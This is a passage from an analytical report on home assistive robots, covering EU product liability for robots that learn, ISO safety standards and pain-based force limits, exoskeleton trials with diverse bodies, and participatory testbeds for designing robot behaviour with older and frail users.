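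Gradual learning raises a similar problem. Suppose nobody changed the robot, but over a year it learned to let go a little earlier each week. The recitals accept that continuous learning can be a substantial modification. This would normally restart the ten-year period after which claims expire, but it is hard to say which day the modification happened. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change also counts as a substantial modification only if the maker did not foresee it, and a maker who sells a learning robot foresees that it will learn.

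The maker could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. The Directive allows this defence if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, whatever the maker itself knew. The argument would be weak here because four trials with a dummy reproduce the fall, but the maker might reply that it could not test every lesson with every setting. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

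A neighbour who bought the same model in November 2026 and had the same fall might have a weaker claim. The 1985 rules would apply to her robot, and the maker could argue that the defect did not exist when it sold the robot. Her lawyer could reply that the update is a new software product from 2027, or that it substantially modified the robot. No court has yet ruled on either argument.

### Whether liability leads makers to lock robots

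A maker that is liable for what its robot learns has a reason to let it learn less. Suppose the teaching function causes one injury a year for every 1,000 robots, and each injury costs the maker €150,000. That is €150 per robot per year. If buyers will pay only €100 a year for the function, the maker loses money by offering it. The function might also prevent two falls a year by fitting the support to each person's body, but the maker receives nothing for preventing them.

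The Directive corrects this only in part. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, a court must take into account any failure to do so. A company that makes a robot's arm too weak or too rigid to help therefore takes more of a risk if it sells the robot to prevent falls than if it sells the same robot as a general household helper.

Makers also have reasons not to approve other people's changes. A maker can be liable for a change it authorises, because that change is within its control. If an unauthorised repairer makes a substantial modification, the repairer may become liable instead. Under the recitals, a maker does not consent to another firm's component merely by making it technically possible to connect or by not prohibiting the connection. A maker can therefore leave the robot open to other firms' parts without approving them, and has less need to lock them out than it may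 fear. Small changes are a greater worry, because they leave the original maker as the only manufacturer.

A maker that froze the robot would still be liable for defects that existed at the time of sale, and for not supplying safety updates while it could. It might try to avoid the second liability by selling a robot that cannot receive updates, because the Directive does not oblige anyone to provide them. But the Machinery Regulation requires that machines with self-evolving behaviour remain correctable, so this would work only for a robot outside that category.

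There is little evidence yet about what makers will do. No robot sold under the new rules has led to a reported claim, and the European Commission has until 9 December 2030 to evaluate the Directive, including whether companies can get insurance. Reed Smith advises companies to keep test records, decide who is responsible for updates, and review contracts and insurance. Its five priorities do not include removing learning functions or shutting out repairers. This is only a law firm's checklist, but it suggests that companies can respond to liability by keeping better records as well as by preventing changes to their robots.

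Waymo kept updating its driverless cars despite recalls and investigations, so legal pressure does not always make a company freeze its software. But Waymo owns its cars and does not have to decide whether customers may teach them. Liability will most likely lead makers of home robots to keep sending their own updates while limiting what families and repairers can change.

Cheaper insurance could reduce that pressure. Araiza-Illan and colleagues list simpler and cheaper insurance and liability for "responsibly produced" robots among the remaining gaps. An insurer might charge less for a robot that records every change and keeps each one within tested limits. That would help a maker with thousands of robots more than a repairer who adapts one, because the repairer has no accident record that an insurer could use to set a price.

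## Whether built-in limits fit users of different bodies and needs

Makers and standards committees set a robot's built-in limits with certain people in mind, and they measured only some of those people. A limit may be too loose, too tight or irrelevant for a user who is smaller, older or more fragile than the people they considered. Repairers who adapt a robot for one person usually do so because the limits its maker tested do not suit that person.

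### Trials with an exoskeleton

A lower-limb exoskeleton is a wearable robot that straps to the trunk and legs. Its motors move the wearer's joints, so a poor fit affects the wearer immediately. *Accounting for Diversity in Robot Design, Testbeds, and Safety Standardization* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2023) reports two weeks of trials at a hospital in Madrid. The trials were part of PROPELLING, a project that used the hospital's test facilities to look for gaps in ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots. They used the Exo-H3, a research model from Technaid that adjusts to the wearer's height and width and, in its active mode, repeats a set walking pattern.

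In the first week, three people were to walk on a treadmill for about six minutes. Sensors tracked their heart rate, breathing and skin response, and software turned the readings into scores for stress and energy use.

| Volunteer | What happened |
|---|---|
| Woman aged 18 to 35, 65–80 kg | Her stress soon reached the top of the scale and her energy use stayed there throughout; her hips hurt slightly at the widest setting, and the device shrieked as she walked |
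| Man aged 45 to 60, 70–90 kg | He walked with much less stress and effort |
| Man aged 70 to 75, 70–90 kg, partly paralysed after a stroke | He could not use the supporting crutches or follow the walking pattern, so he only stood; the device pressed on his groin |

After the walk, the woman said she was afraid of falling, which she had not expected. She felt she could not overpower the machine if it went wrong.

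Sixteen people volunteered for the second week, eight male and eight female by sex at birth. Three could not wear the robot. It was too small for one man's shoulders, back and abdomen, and one slightly built woman was tall enough but slipped through it. The third, who identified as non-binary, had about average shoulder width and knee height, but a short trunk and large breasts kept the robot from closing. Women with similar breast size and longer trunks could wear it. Neither the design nor the test protocol accounted for breast size.

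Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch call such effects intersectional, meaning that two or more personal characteristics interact to produce a problem that none explains alone. Adjustable straps may not solve it, because the robot has to fit a person on every measurement at once. If a robot accommodates 95 per cent of people on each of five body measurements, and the measurements are independent, it fits only 77 per cent of people on all five. Real measurements tend to be correlated, so the true share would be higher, but a designer who checks them one at a time will still overestimate how many people the robot fits.

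The trials are better evidence about fit than about differences between the sexes. The stress comparison involved one woman and one healthy man, and Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch themselves suggest that the frame may have been wrong for her pelvis. Three of the 16 volunteers were excluded, so the true exclusion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 46 per cent. The trials recorded no injuries, so the link to safety rests on other research, which associates fear of falling with later falls.

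The experimenters triggered protective stops without warning while the 13 people who could wear the robot stood up, sat down and walked on slopes. Afterwards, six saw no risk of falling from such a stop and four were unsure. All 13 were healthy, and many were students or researchers connected with the test facility. The man who had had a stroke had needed a tether, technicians and a physiotherapist to stay upright in the first week. He might have answered differently, but the facility was not equipped to test him safely.

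Later readjustment can fix only some of these failures. A maker could retrain the walking pattern to suit a man with one weak leg, but could not widen a frame with a software update.

### What ISO 13482 leaves to the maker

PROPELLING examined the 2014 edition of ISO's *Robots and robotic devices*, which covers robots that improve the lives of their users "irrespective of age or capability". Under the EU's old machinery directive, a maker that followed the standard could presume that its robot met the corresponding legal requirements. Yet ISO warned that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts existed when it published the standard.

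According to Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, makers following the standard should consider how human anatomy varies when they look for hazards, but its design advice refers only to typical body sizes among the intended users. It has no specific provisions for women, older people or people with particular medical conditions. It gives little guidance on how far a wearer can safely adjust the robot, or on how to stop an exoskeleton when its wearer is on the stairs. It lists instability while travelling and collisions with walls as hazards, but does not apply them to exoskeletons.

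They propose that the standard should:

- require designs that suit different anatomies, including women's, and the needs of older people, people with medical conditions and people who walk again after using a wheelchair;
- require testbeds that can accommodate the same people;
- list hazards for particular groups of users, and warn makers to be careful when they apply the general requirements to those groups;
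- take account of differences in stress when specifying emergency and protective stops;
- make the instructions state which people can safely use the robot.

They would set a minimum level of safety for everyone and personalise stops beyond that minimum. They also object to selling safety as an extra, for instance by offering safe handling of uneven ground only in a deluxe model.

Under most of these proposals, as under the standard they criticise, a maker can "take into account" women's bodies without changing anything. The list of suitable users is more useful because a tester can check it and a buyer can read it before paying. With such a list, the three excluded volunteers still could not have worn the Exo-H3, but they would have known not to buy one.

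### The second edition

ISO has since rewritten the standard. The draft it put to a vote in 2024, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, drops robots that carry people and adds a detailed chapter on wearable robots. That chapter has headings on loss of power, physical stress, instability, collisions, putting the robot on and taking it off, and assistance that pushes a joint beyond its range of motion. These include several of the hazards that PROPELLING found missing for exoskeletons.

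Judging by its structure, the draft does much less about differences between users. None of its headings concerns women, older people or a medical condition, and its list of main changes mentions no requirements for particular groups. According to Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, ISO promised in the introduction to the 2014 edition that future editions would include such requirements. The draft's introduction contains no such promise. ISO instead leaves the problem to makers. In a footnote to older standards on approach speeds and body measurements, it tells them to consider whether the figures are relevant to the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children".

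In June 2026 ISO still listed the new edition as a final draft awaiting approval. Intertek's webinar advertisement, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already refers to an updated 2026 standard, so the new edition has probably been published or soon will be. A separate ISO working draft from April 2026, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, still describes service robots as usable by people of any age or ability.

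### The pain studies behind the force limits

The home robot's arm can hit or squeeze someone even though it does not enclose their body. For industrial robots, ISO/TS 15066 covers separation distances and the force and pressure of accidental contact. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that such contact must not go beyond the onset of pain at any of 29 places on the body or cause even slight injuries.

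The specification lets a robot clamp a person's chest or hand with up to 140 newtons, but the face with only 65. It also limits pressure, because a small contact area concentrates the force. On the back of the hand, the limit is about 200 newtons per square centimetre. A force of 140 newtons is within that limit over one square centimetre, but exceeds it over half a square centimetre.

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study for DGUV, the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes how researchers held volunteers still in a test rig and measured the force and pressure at which each of the 29 places began to hurt. The volunteers were 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metal workers. DGUV reports large differences between the volunteers.

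A committee must still decide where in that range to set the limit. ISO/TS 15066 uses the 75th percentile of the measured pressures, so about three quarters of the healthy adults in the study had felt pain at a lower pressure. That may be acceptable for a rare accident at work, since slight pain is not an injury, but it is a poor basis for assuming that a frail person has a large margin of safety.

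According to *A Statistical Model*, the pressure figures from Mainz apply only when a semi-sharp part of a robot clamps the body. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* traces the limits for impacts to surveys of earlier literature. Researchers have since filled part of this gap in further work for DGUV, in which they clamped and struck volunteers with slowly increasing intensity until it hurt slightly, and derived a new set of limits. But more measurements do not necessarily cover a wider range of people. Two other research teams measured pain from pressure in 40 and 90 volunteers, all of them healthy men.

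### A frail woman and a child

Everyone in the Mainz sample was between 18 and 66, so it provides no direct evidence about the older woman or her grandchild. The sample is also small. If one adult in 100 is unusually sensitive to pressure, a random sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of including no one that sensitive.

Pain may also be the wrong measure for her. The specification relies on it because researchers lack accurate figures for the onset of slight injury and expect pain to begin before injury does. Someone with thin skin and little feeling in her hands could bruise before she feels pain. If so, a study of pain among frail people would produce too high a limit, even with thousands of volunteers.

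The grandchild's height matters as much as the child's sensitivity to pain. An arm that passes at the level of the woman's chest may be level with the child's face, where even an adult's clamping limit is less than half the limit for the chest. A maker who sets the limit by which part of an adult's body the arm could trap will apply the wrong figure to a child, whatever the pain studies found.

### Differences in accepted risk

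People with similar bodies can want different behaviour from a robot. Prabhakar and Billard (2022), in *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration*, compare this to driving, where some people prefer a slow, cautious style and others accept a faster, more aggressive one. Cautious users stop using a robot that seems risky, while people who tolerate more risk get frustrated with a very cautious one and may stop using it too.

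Suppose a woman is comfortable only when a robot's arm approaches at 0.2 metres per second or less, while her neighbour gives up on any robot slower than 0.4. No single speed suits them both, even if both speeds are physically safe.

Prabhakar and Billard propose adding a personal safety filter to the ordinary one. Users demonstrate or watch movements and label them safe, risky or unsafe, and software learns each user's boundary from the labels. In their example, a robot tosses objects to a person who at first labels only slow throws safe, then relabels fast ones as safe after gaining experience. Users don't have to state their limits as numbers, which would require technical knowledge of how the arm moves.

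The robot can save users time by asking mainly about movements near the boundary between what they accept and what they reject. With 16 possible speeds, four questions that each halve the remaining range are enough to find the fastest one a person accepts. But Prabhakar and Billard want robots that do several tasks to have a separate filter for each, because someone may judge pouring water differently from wiping a table. For ten tasks, a user would face 40 questions, and more whenever her preferences changed.

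The proposal includes no experiment, so it is unknown whether people with personal filters keep using their robots for longer. Like the woman's larger minimum distance, a personal filter can only make the robot more cautious. The neighbour benefits only if the maker sets the common limit as high as physical safety allows and lets users who want more caution add it.

### Wider samples before the sale

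Designers could respond to these differences by keeping limits fixed but measuring a much wider range of people first. This would help users who cannot judge a limit for themselves and protect visitors as well as owners. But the data would be hard to collect, because an ethics committee may well refuse to let researchers press on a frail 85-year-old or a child until it hurts.

Critics object that a limit strict enough for the frailest person will be too strict for most others. A simple model treats the body as a spring, so that the peak force of a collision is:

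force = speed × √(mass × stiffness)

Suppose the effective mass is 4 kilograms and the chest's stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre. ISO/TS 15066 allows 280 newtons for a brief impact on the chest, twice its limit for clamping. The arm may therefore move at up to 0.89 metres per second. If a study of frail people led a committee to halve the limit, the permitted speed would fall to 0.44 metres per second for every user, frail or not.

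How much a limit reduces the arm's usefulness depends on the task. Halving the speed adds perhaps a second when the arm hands over a glass. Also applying a limit of 140 newtons to the arm's support would be much more serious, because the woman leans on it with up to 200 newtons. A strict limit on pressure may barely reduce the arm's usefulness, since the maker can often meet it by doubling the padded area that touches her.

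Makers could also set separate limits for different groups of users, or sell a robot in several sizes. This answers much of the objection that built-in limits don't fit everyone in the case of an exoskeleton, which has one wearer at a time. It works less well for a home robot, because a woman and her grandchild may share the same one. The robot would have to recognise whom it might hit, or keep to the stricter limit whenever anyone besides the woman was near.

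### Limits set for one person after delivery

The alternative is to fit the limits to the user once she has the robot. A physiotherapist could measure how hard the woman leans, examine her skin and set the arm's force limit accordingly. The limit would then be based on her own body rather than on the average adult or the frailest person in a large sample.

The objection is that this requires someone competent. The technician who lowered the arm's force limit because of her bruises helped cause her fall. A physiotherapist understands bodies but may not know how long the arm takes to stop. Each visit also costs money, and the setting may be out of date a few months after a hip operation.

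Labelling movements still leaves a need for expertise, because the labels record what a person finds acceptable, not what her bones can withstand. Her judgement may also change quickly. The woman in the first week at Madrid became afraid of falling within a few minutes of walking in the exoskeleton, so a filter that had learned from her earlier answers would have allowed too much. In the second week, however, people's answers about when a protective stop would worry them hardly changed after they had experienced one.

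Over several years, a user's willingness to accept risk and her body's ability to withstand a collision can change in opposite directions. Prabhakar and Billard expect many users to accept more risk as they grow familiar with a robot, and they want the safety filter to adjust accordingly. But an older woman's bones may weaken during the same years, so a filter that adjusted to her growing confidence would let the robot's arm move faster while collisions became more dangerous to her.

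## What testbeds with diverse users can tell designers and modifiers

A *participatory testbed* is a realistic test setting, such as a furnished flat in a rehabilitation centre or a spare room in a care home, where the people who will live or work with a robot help to judge and shape its behaviour. A maker can measure how hard a robot's arm pushes without asking anyone, but only the person it pushes can say that the help came too early or that she would rather have used the armrest. A maker can run a testbed before selling a robot, and a care home or repairer can run one after altering it.

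### How a participatory testbed runs

Suppose the home robot's maker wants to know how the arm should help people out of a chair.

1. The organisers recruit people for whom the arm might work badly, such as people who are very short, hard of hearing, weak on one side or afraid of falling. They also invite carers and relatives. Nobody leans on the arm until it has passed tests with a weighted dummy.
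2. The participants use the robot for a real purpose in a realistic room. They get up to answer the door, for example, instead of standing up on command. The organisers record the forces and what people say, and they also watch for people who quietly avoid the arm.
3. Participants and engineers change the robot's behaviour together. They might make the arm move earlier, lower or more slowly, and the engineers save every version.
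4. The same people try the new version, to see whether it helps them. New people try it too, because the first group may have learned to work around the robot's faults. Any change that affects force or stopping time goes back to the dummy before a person tries it.
5. The organisers and participants decide what to fix and what to leave adjustable. If a certain force bruises people, the maker sets a fixed limit below it. If people want different heights and every height they tried was safe, the maker leaves that range open. If a setting that helps one user endangers another, the maker has to redesign the arm or state who should not use it.

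Disagreements are easier to resolve if the organisers ask people what would make them accept the behaviour they did not choose. This question comes from EETAS, a workshop method for ethical trade-offs that Menon, Carta and colleagues describe in *Improving Public Engagement with Ethical Complexities of Assistive Robots*. The older woman may not want the robot to tell her daughter about a missed pill, but she might accept it if the robot asks her permission first. The maker could then fix the rule that the robot must ask, and leave the answer to her.

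A testbed does a different job from a laboratory safety test or a survey:

| | Laboratory safety test | Participatory testbed | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Mostly dummies and measuring instruments | People who would use the robot, and those around them | Anyone who answers |
| Typical size | Thousands of repetitions | Ten to 30 people, a few trials each | Hundreds or thousands of answers |
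| What it can find | Excessive force, slow stops, fairly rare faults | Poor fit, confusion, conflicting wishes | How common an opinion is |
| What it misses | Whether the behaviour suits anyone | Rare injuries | How people react to a robot that moves |

### Changing one's mind after meeting the robot

People are poor at predicting what they will want from a robot. In *Situated Participatory Design*, Stegner, Senft and Mutlu (2023) worked with nine residents of a senior living facility in the American Midwest, aged 77 to 94. The robot, a slim Stretch RE1 that is 141 centimetres tall and can lift 1.5 kilograms, carried post, water and ice, and picked things up from the floor.

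Each resident first spent an hour with the researchers. They discussed where the resident needed help, saw what the robot could do, and designed and acted out one task. The robot then visited on two other days for about 15 minutes each time, without a researcher in the room. Two researchers out of sight controlled its movements and speech. They listened through the door because its microphone worked badly. After each visit the resident could ask for changes.

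A few residents kept their designs much as they were, while the rest changed theirs significantly. One had wanted the robot to deliver the post in silence, but it moved slowly and was out of view as it came in, so the resident asked for spoken updates and later for conversation. Another chose delivery of the morning newspaper, but the paper came late and delayed the robot, so this resident asked for ice for an afternoon cocktail instead, a task nobody had discussed. A third could not say in advance how the robot should behave, but easily gave it instructions once it was in the room.

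The visits also revealed practical problems that an interview would probably have missed. A parked scooter blocked the robot's path, one resident had a visitor, and another couldn't hear the robot at all. Two residents stepped in to help because they thought it was lost or about to hit something. Such help matters for safety because a person who reaches out to guide a robot may be somewhere its maker didn't expect.

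Participants spent less than two hours with the robot rather than living with it, and Stegner and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty may wear off and that preferences may continue to change. People operated the robot throughout, so it learned nothing. The study is good evidence that designers should let people try a robot before settling its behaviour, but it provides no evidence about whether a robot that learns from them stays safe.

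Contact with a robot can also make people trust it less. In *Aligning Robot's Behaviours and Users' Perceptions Through Participatory Prototyping*, Carreno-Medrano, Tian and colleagues (2021) asked 12 university staff to program Pepper, a humanoid on wheels, for a public place. They first worked in simulation. A month later, 11 of them revised their designs on a physical Pepper that they watched by video link. Both groups had designed a way for the robot to look after a lost child, and a researcher played the child.

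After the second workshop, the participants rated the robot significantly lower on trust, reliability and expected success. Some of their reasons had more to do with the task than with the robot. They realised that a gesture that had seemed harmless might upset a child, or that a lost child needs a person's judgement. Lower trust is a useful result if the earlier trust was too high, though it may disappoint a maker who hoped the testbed would win people over.

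### An expert who teaches on the spot

Engineers usually turn what participants say into software after the participants have left. In *LEADOR*, Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan (2021) propose that a *domain expert*, such as a teacher or therapist, should instead teach the robot while it works with the people it is meant to help. The expert and the engineers first define the problem, design the interaction, and choose what the robot can sense and do. The engineers then build a teaching tool, and the expert uses it in the real setting.

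In the version Winkle and colleagues tried, the robot suggests an action, such as praising a runner, and the expert approves or rejects it. The expert can also choose another action at any time. The robot learns from these decisions, and once its suggestions seem good enough, the expert can let it act alone. Until then, none of its suggestions reach the user without the expert's approval.

LEADOR grew out of two earlier studies. In one, 75 children at two schools played a game about food chains with a Nao robot. The robot was passive with some of the children. With 25 others, a psychologist controlled the robot and taught it during the sessions. With the rest, it then acted autonomously and behaved much as it had under her supervision. For instance, it had learned to congratulate a child about two seconds after an animal in the game ate something.

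The other study took place in a university gym, where Pepper coached ten people through a 27-session running programme. A fitness instructor helped design the robot over six meetings and then taught it beside the treadmill.

| Who decided what the robot did | Sessions |
|---|---|
| The instructor, while teaching it | 151 |
| The robot, from what he had taught it | 32 |
| Fixed rules based on the instructor's advice | 49 |

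The taught robot behaved better than the one with fixed rules. The instructor also adapted his teaching to each runner, and the robot learned to treat them differently. When the sessions became harder, he asked for a period of walking at the end. The engineers added it, and he taught the robot how to behave during the walking before letting it operate on its own. Rules the engineers had written beforehand could not have covered the walking period, because it was not yet part of the session.

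These results favour readjustment during use, at least for encouragement and timing. They are much weaker evidence for readjusting force, because a mistake there can injure someone. In both studies the experts were still rejecting many suggestions at the end of teaching, although they then judged the autonomous robot favourably. Winkle and colleagues leave open how the suggestions affected the experts' choices. Instructors who see many suggestions may come to accept some they would not have thought of.

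Winkle and colleagues say a key limitation is that the children and runners had no part in designing the robots. They suggest that an older person at home could be both the user and the expert, since she knows her own needs best. This would work when the older woman chooses how often the robot reminds her of things, but she would still need a physiotherapist beside her for lessons about force.

### Opinions about robots that nobody could change

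Researchers can also ask people about robots without letting them alter one. This is cheaper and safer than running a testbed, and it can show researchers which questions to examine in one.

The robots in *Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) were wellbeing coaches that lead people through mental exercises. The 22 participants came from three groups in Cambridge: six visitors to a science festival, 12 people at a conference for women in computer science, and four academics interested in the history and philosophy of science. The festival visitors tried a robot, while the others watched a video. All 22 then wrote down their concerns on a form that asked about physical safety, privacy and other ethical issues.

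Two participants asked for safety measures in the robot's design, and one of them wanted as many as possible. A festival visitor suggested taking robots out of use from time to time, perhaps for a month, to test them for inappropriate behaviour they had learned. Two people wanted makers to test robots on a wide range of people. The study can't be used to estimate how common these views are among the public, because the numbers are small and the form had prompted people to think about safety. It does show that people without a stake in the engineering debate can want both built-in limits and later checks.

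Taking away a home robot for a month of testing would be hard on a woman who needs its help to stand up. The maker could instead copy what her robot has learned onto a test machine and try it there with dummies and volunteers. She would keep her robot, though testing the copy would not reveal worn motors or a loose joint in her own machine.

For *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention*, Mital, Gnisa and colleagues (2026) put four dilemmas on posters at a five-day public event in Karlsruhe, Germany. Visitors chose between two actions for the robot and wrote possible consequences on coloured notes.

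| Situation | The robot could | Or it could |
|---|---|---|
| A child runs into the road | Stop the child | Tell the parents |
| An older woman looks for change while a queue waits | Help her pay | Ask other customers to help |
| Two children fight at school | Separate them | Call a teacher |
| Two patients need scarce care | Decide who goes first | Wait for a doctor |

The visitors left 65 notes. Many wanted the robot to stop the child in the road immediately. They were more hesitant about the fight, and suggested that the robot watch, give a warning or fetch an adult. Several rejected a robot choosing between patients. Mital and colleagues could not count the votes because visitors used the colours inconsistently. The researchers also collected no information about who the visitors were.

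The posters also left out what the robots can physically do. The robot in the school dilemma was a Nao, which is so small it could hardly pull two children apart. Someone who approves of a robot stopping a child in the road may think differently after seeing how hard it has to grip. A testbed could let people feel that grip on their own arms, at a safe level, before they decide.

In EETAS, people invent the dilemmas themselves. Teams receive a plain description of a robot and a list of principles, such as obeying commands, keeping people safe and protecting their privacy. They look for situations where the principles conflict, such as a user asking for an alcoholic drink that may harm him. Teams then swap situations and decide what the robot should do. They can move sliding bars on a wooden-block toy to show the balance they prefer.

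Menon and colleagues tried this with fewer than 20 people. Participants without a background in robotics rated their understanding of the trade-offs at 2.6 out of 5 beforehand and 3.8 afterwards, while ratings from those with one rose from 3.4 to 4.2. Self-ratings are weak evidence of learning, and 93 per cent of the participants had a background in design. Because the robot was hypothetical, the pilot could not show whether participants would still want the same behaviour from a real one.

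### What 12 people can reveal

Small groups are good at finding common problems. If a problem affects a share p of all users, the chance that it affects at least one of n randomly chosen participants is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 12 participants, a problem that affects 10 per cent of users has about a 72 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of appearing at least once. A problem that affects 2 per cent has only about a 22 per cent chance. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing each problem, the organisers would need 29 participants for the first and 149 for the second.

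These figures assume that the organisers learn of every problem a participant has. If only half of the people with the more common problem mention it, the chance that the organisers hear of it from 12 participants falls from 72 to 46 per cent. Older people who are grateful for the robot, or who worry about seeming difficult, may well keep quiet, so organisers have reason to measure forces and film movements as well as ask questions.

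Disagreements between users are easier to find in a small testbed than faults are. If 70 per cent of users want the robot to knock and wait and 30 per cent want it to come straight in, a group of 12 users has about a 99 per cent chance of including both kinds. The maker will therefore nearly always learn from a small testbed that the robot needs a setting for this, though not which default would suit most people.

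Deliberately recruiting diverse participants can greatly improve the odds of finding a problem. Suppose 8 per cent of users are weak on one side and the arm's timing is wrong for half of them, or 4 per cent of all users. A random group of 12 has a 39 per cent chance of including someone affected. If the organisers make sure that six of the 12 are weak on one side, the chance rises to 98 per cent. The exoskeleton trials in Madrid turned up a combination of body measurements that nobody had planned for, and an average group of volunteers might not have included anyone with it.

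A group chosen in this way cannot show how common a problem is, because it contains a far higher proportion of people with unusual needs than the population does. If three of the six have trouble with the arm, the maker knows that the problem exists and should work out who is likely to have it, but cannot infer what share of its customers will.

Testbeds with diverse users don't help much with rare injuries. If 12 people each make 20 hand-overs and nobody is hurt, the maker can use the 3/n rule to exclude only injury rates above roughly one in 80 hand-overs. The maker still needs a test rig for rarer injuries, and it would be wrong to use people instead.

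### A testbed for one household

A repairer who adapts a robot for one woman doesn't need a sample of users to find out whether it suits her, because she is the only person who will lean on it. He can test the altered arm with a dummy that matches her weight, let her try it with someone ready to catch her, then adjust it and try again. But he also has to think about her visitors, who may include a child.

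If the maker's testbed had recorded how hard its participants leaned, and the maker had put the range in the handbook, the technician who lowered the arm's force limit would have had a reason to measure how hard the woman leaned first. A useful record would list the settings people tried, their bodies and abilities, and which combinations went badly. The maker would have to group the participants broadly enough that nobody could identify them.

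Such a record goes out of date when the maker retrains the model that controls the arm. The maker can rerun the dummy tests overnight, but it cannot call 12 frail people back every month. It could ask a few of them to try each major update and bring back the full group only when an update changes how the arm touches people.

### Zones, facilities and sandboxes

Few repairers or small makers could afford a furnished flat with force sensors and a physiotherapist. Several public schemes could host such tests, though none was set up only for this purpose.

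Japan has run robot zones for more than 20 years. In 2003 the government approved one in Fukuoka, where makers could test walking robots on public streets that traffic rules normally closed to them. Other areas followed, including a zone in Sagami, near Tokyo, that has concentrated since 2013 on robots that support daily life. These zones change the rules about where a robot may go, but they generally don't require makers to recruit particular kinds of people. Testing on a busy street exposes a robot to many kinds of people, but they don't depend on the robot and nobody asks them to redesign it.

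Since 2023 the European Union has helped to fund four networks of Testing and Experimentation Facilities, for health care, manufacturing, farming and cities. Makers use them to test AI systems and robots that are nearly ready for sale, in places such as hospitals and factories. The health network would suit the home robot best, because it can offer clinical staff as well as equipment. None of the four has a general requirement to test with a diverse group of users. A maker who asks only for a test of the robot's navigation can get a good result without learning whether a person with one weak arm could use the robot.

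An *AI regulatory sandbox* is a programme in which a firm develops or tests an AI system for a limited time under a plan agreed with a public authority. Under the EU's AI Act, a firm that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not risk a fine for breaking the Act, but it remains liable for harm to others. The Act gave each EU country until 2 August 2026 to have at least one sandbox running. The political agreement on the Digital Omnibus in May 2026 moved that deadline to August 2027, so a firm cannot yet count on every country having one.

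The home robot's maker may have to wait longer for a sandbox if it sells the robot as machinery. Under the Act's original wording, sandboxes are open to high-risk AI in that group of products only once the EU has written the Act's requirements into the law on those products. For machinery, that may take until August 2028.

The Act does not require diverse participants either. Where it allows tests in real conditions outside a sandbox, participants must normally give informed consent and be able to withdraw, and the organisers must protect those who are vulnerable because of age or disability. These rules are good for frail volunteers but give makers no reason to recruit them. A firm can comply more easily by testing its robot only on healthy 30-year-olds than by including the people who will depend on it.

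A publicly funded facility could change this by charging lower fees to makers who include the users named in their own sales material, or an authority could ask to see who took part before it accepts a sandbox plan. Either step would add cost and delay, mostly for small firms, so it seems most reasonable for robots that touch or support people.

In their roadmap for responsible robotics, Araiza-Illan and colleagues call for testbeds that examine ethical harms. These are harder to test for than injuries because a dummy cannot feel deceived or watched. A testbed could check whether people understand when the robot's cameras are on, or whether they notice that a person is controlling it from another room. It would be much less useful for harms that build up slowly, because two 15-minute visits will not show that a woman has come to rely on the robot for company or stopped walking. To detect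 such harms, the organisers would have to follow people in their homes for months, which would make the test close to ordinary use.

### Consultation without influence

A firm can invite older people to a workshop without changing the robot in response to their views. The EETAS pilot measured what participants thought they had learned, and Menon and colleagues left the question of whether people's preferences can affect a robot's design to a later workshop. Stegner and colleagues gave their participants more influence, because a resident who asked for a change could see it at the robot's next visit.

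Even there, people had more influence over the robot's behaviour than over its physical design. When residents could not understand its speech, the researchers slowed it down, chose a deeper voice and added a loudspeaker. A resident in a wheelchair felt unable to communicate with the robot because it was too tall, but its height stayed at 141 centimetres. By the time a maker has a robot that people can safely try, it may already have paid for the moulds and motors. Makers who want advice about the body should therefore ask earlier, using cardboard or foam models.

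Consultation is harder to ignore if the maker states beforehand which results would lead it to change the robot or delay the sale. The maker could also publish what participants asked for and explain each refusal. Some refusals will be right, such as when a participant wants the arm to move too fast to stop safely.

### Who volunteers

People who volunteer to meet a robot probably like robots more than those who stay away. Stegner and colleagues acknowledge this about the residents in their study. Participants also had to be able to consent for themselves, which excluded people with severe cognitive impairments, a large group in assisted living. Menon and colleagues point to a survey on the acceptance of social robots in which only 5 per cent of respondents were over 55. They also made an online version of EETAS, with filmed scenes of a robot, that people can use alone if they can't or won't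 attend a workshop.

Taking the robot to people can help too. Four of Stegner and colleagues' participants might not have been able to travel to another site or do some of the activities, because they used wheelchairs or had trouble with their hands. Axelsson and colleagues mention citizens' assemblies, which choose members of the public by lottery and ask them to reach decisions together. An assembly would be a fair way to settle what robots may record in public places, because questions about what society should allow need a representative group. But a lottery picks few people with rare conditions, so organisers need to recruit unusual participants deliberately when they are studying fit, such as whom a robot arm bruises.

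### Putting frail people at risk

Makers could often learn most from the reactions of the people whom a mistake would hurt most. If organisers leave these people out of a testbed, they first meet the robot at home, with nobody there to help if something goes wrong. But the testbed itself may also injure or frighten them. One resident in Stegner and colleagues' study smiled when the robot came in, then became so distressed as it moved around that he or she withdrew.

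Organisers can reduce the risk by starting with a dummy, then moving to healthy adults, and only then asking frail people to lean on the arm, with a harness and a physiotherapist. But by the time a frail person tries the robot, it may already be tuned to healthy adults, and engineers may be reluctant to start again. Inviting frail people to watch and comment at the design stage, without touching the robot, partly avoids this problem.

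Consent also requires honesty about who controls the robot. The runners in the gym knew that the instructor was supervising, but not how much of the robot's behaviour came from him. That seems acceptable when the robot is only offering encouragement. But someone who puts her weight on a robot's arm should know whether a person or a program is controlling it, since she may take more risks if she thinks an expert is in control.

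### When most people prefer the dangerous setting

Suppose 11 of 12 participants find the robot's warning sound annoying and ask the maker to turn it down. The twelfth is hard of hearing and would back into the arm if the sound were quieter. A majority vote would lead to the wrong decision, because keeping the sound loud only makes the others less comfortable, while turning it down could make her lose her balance.

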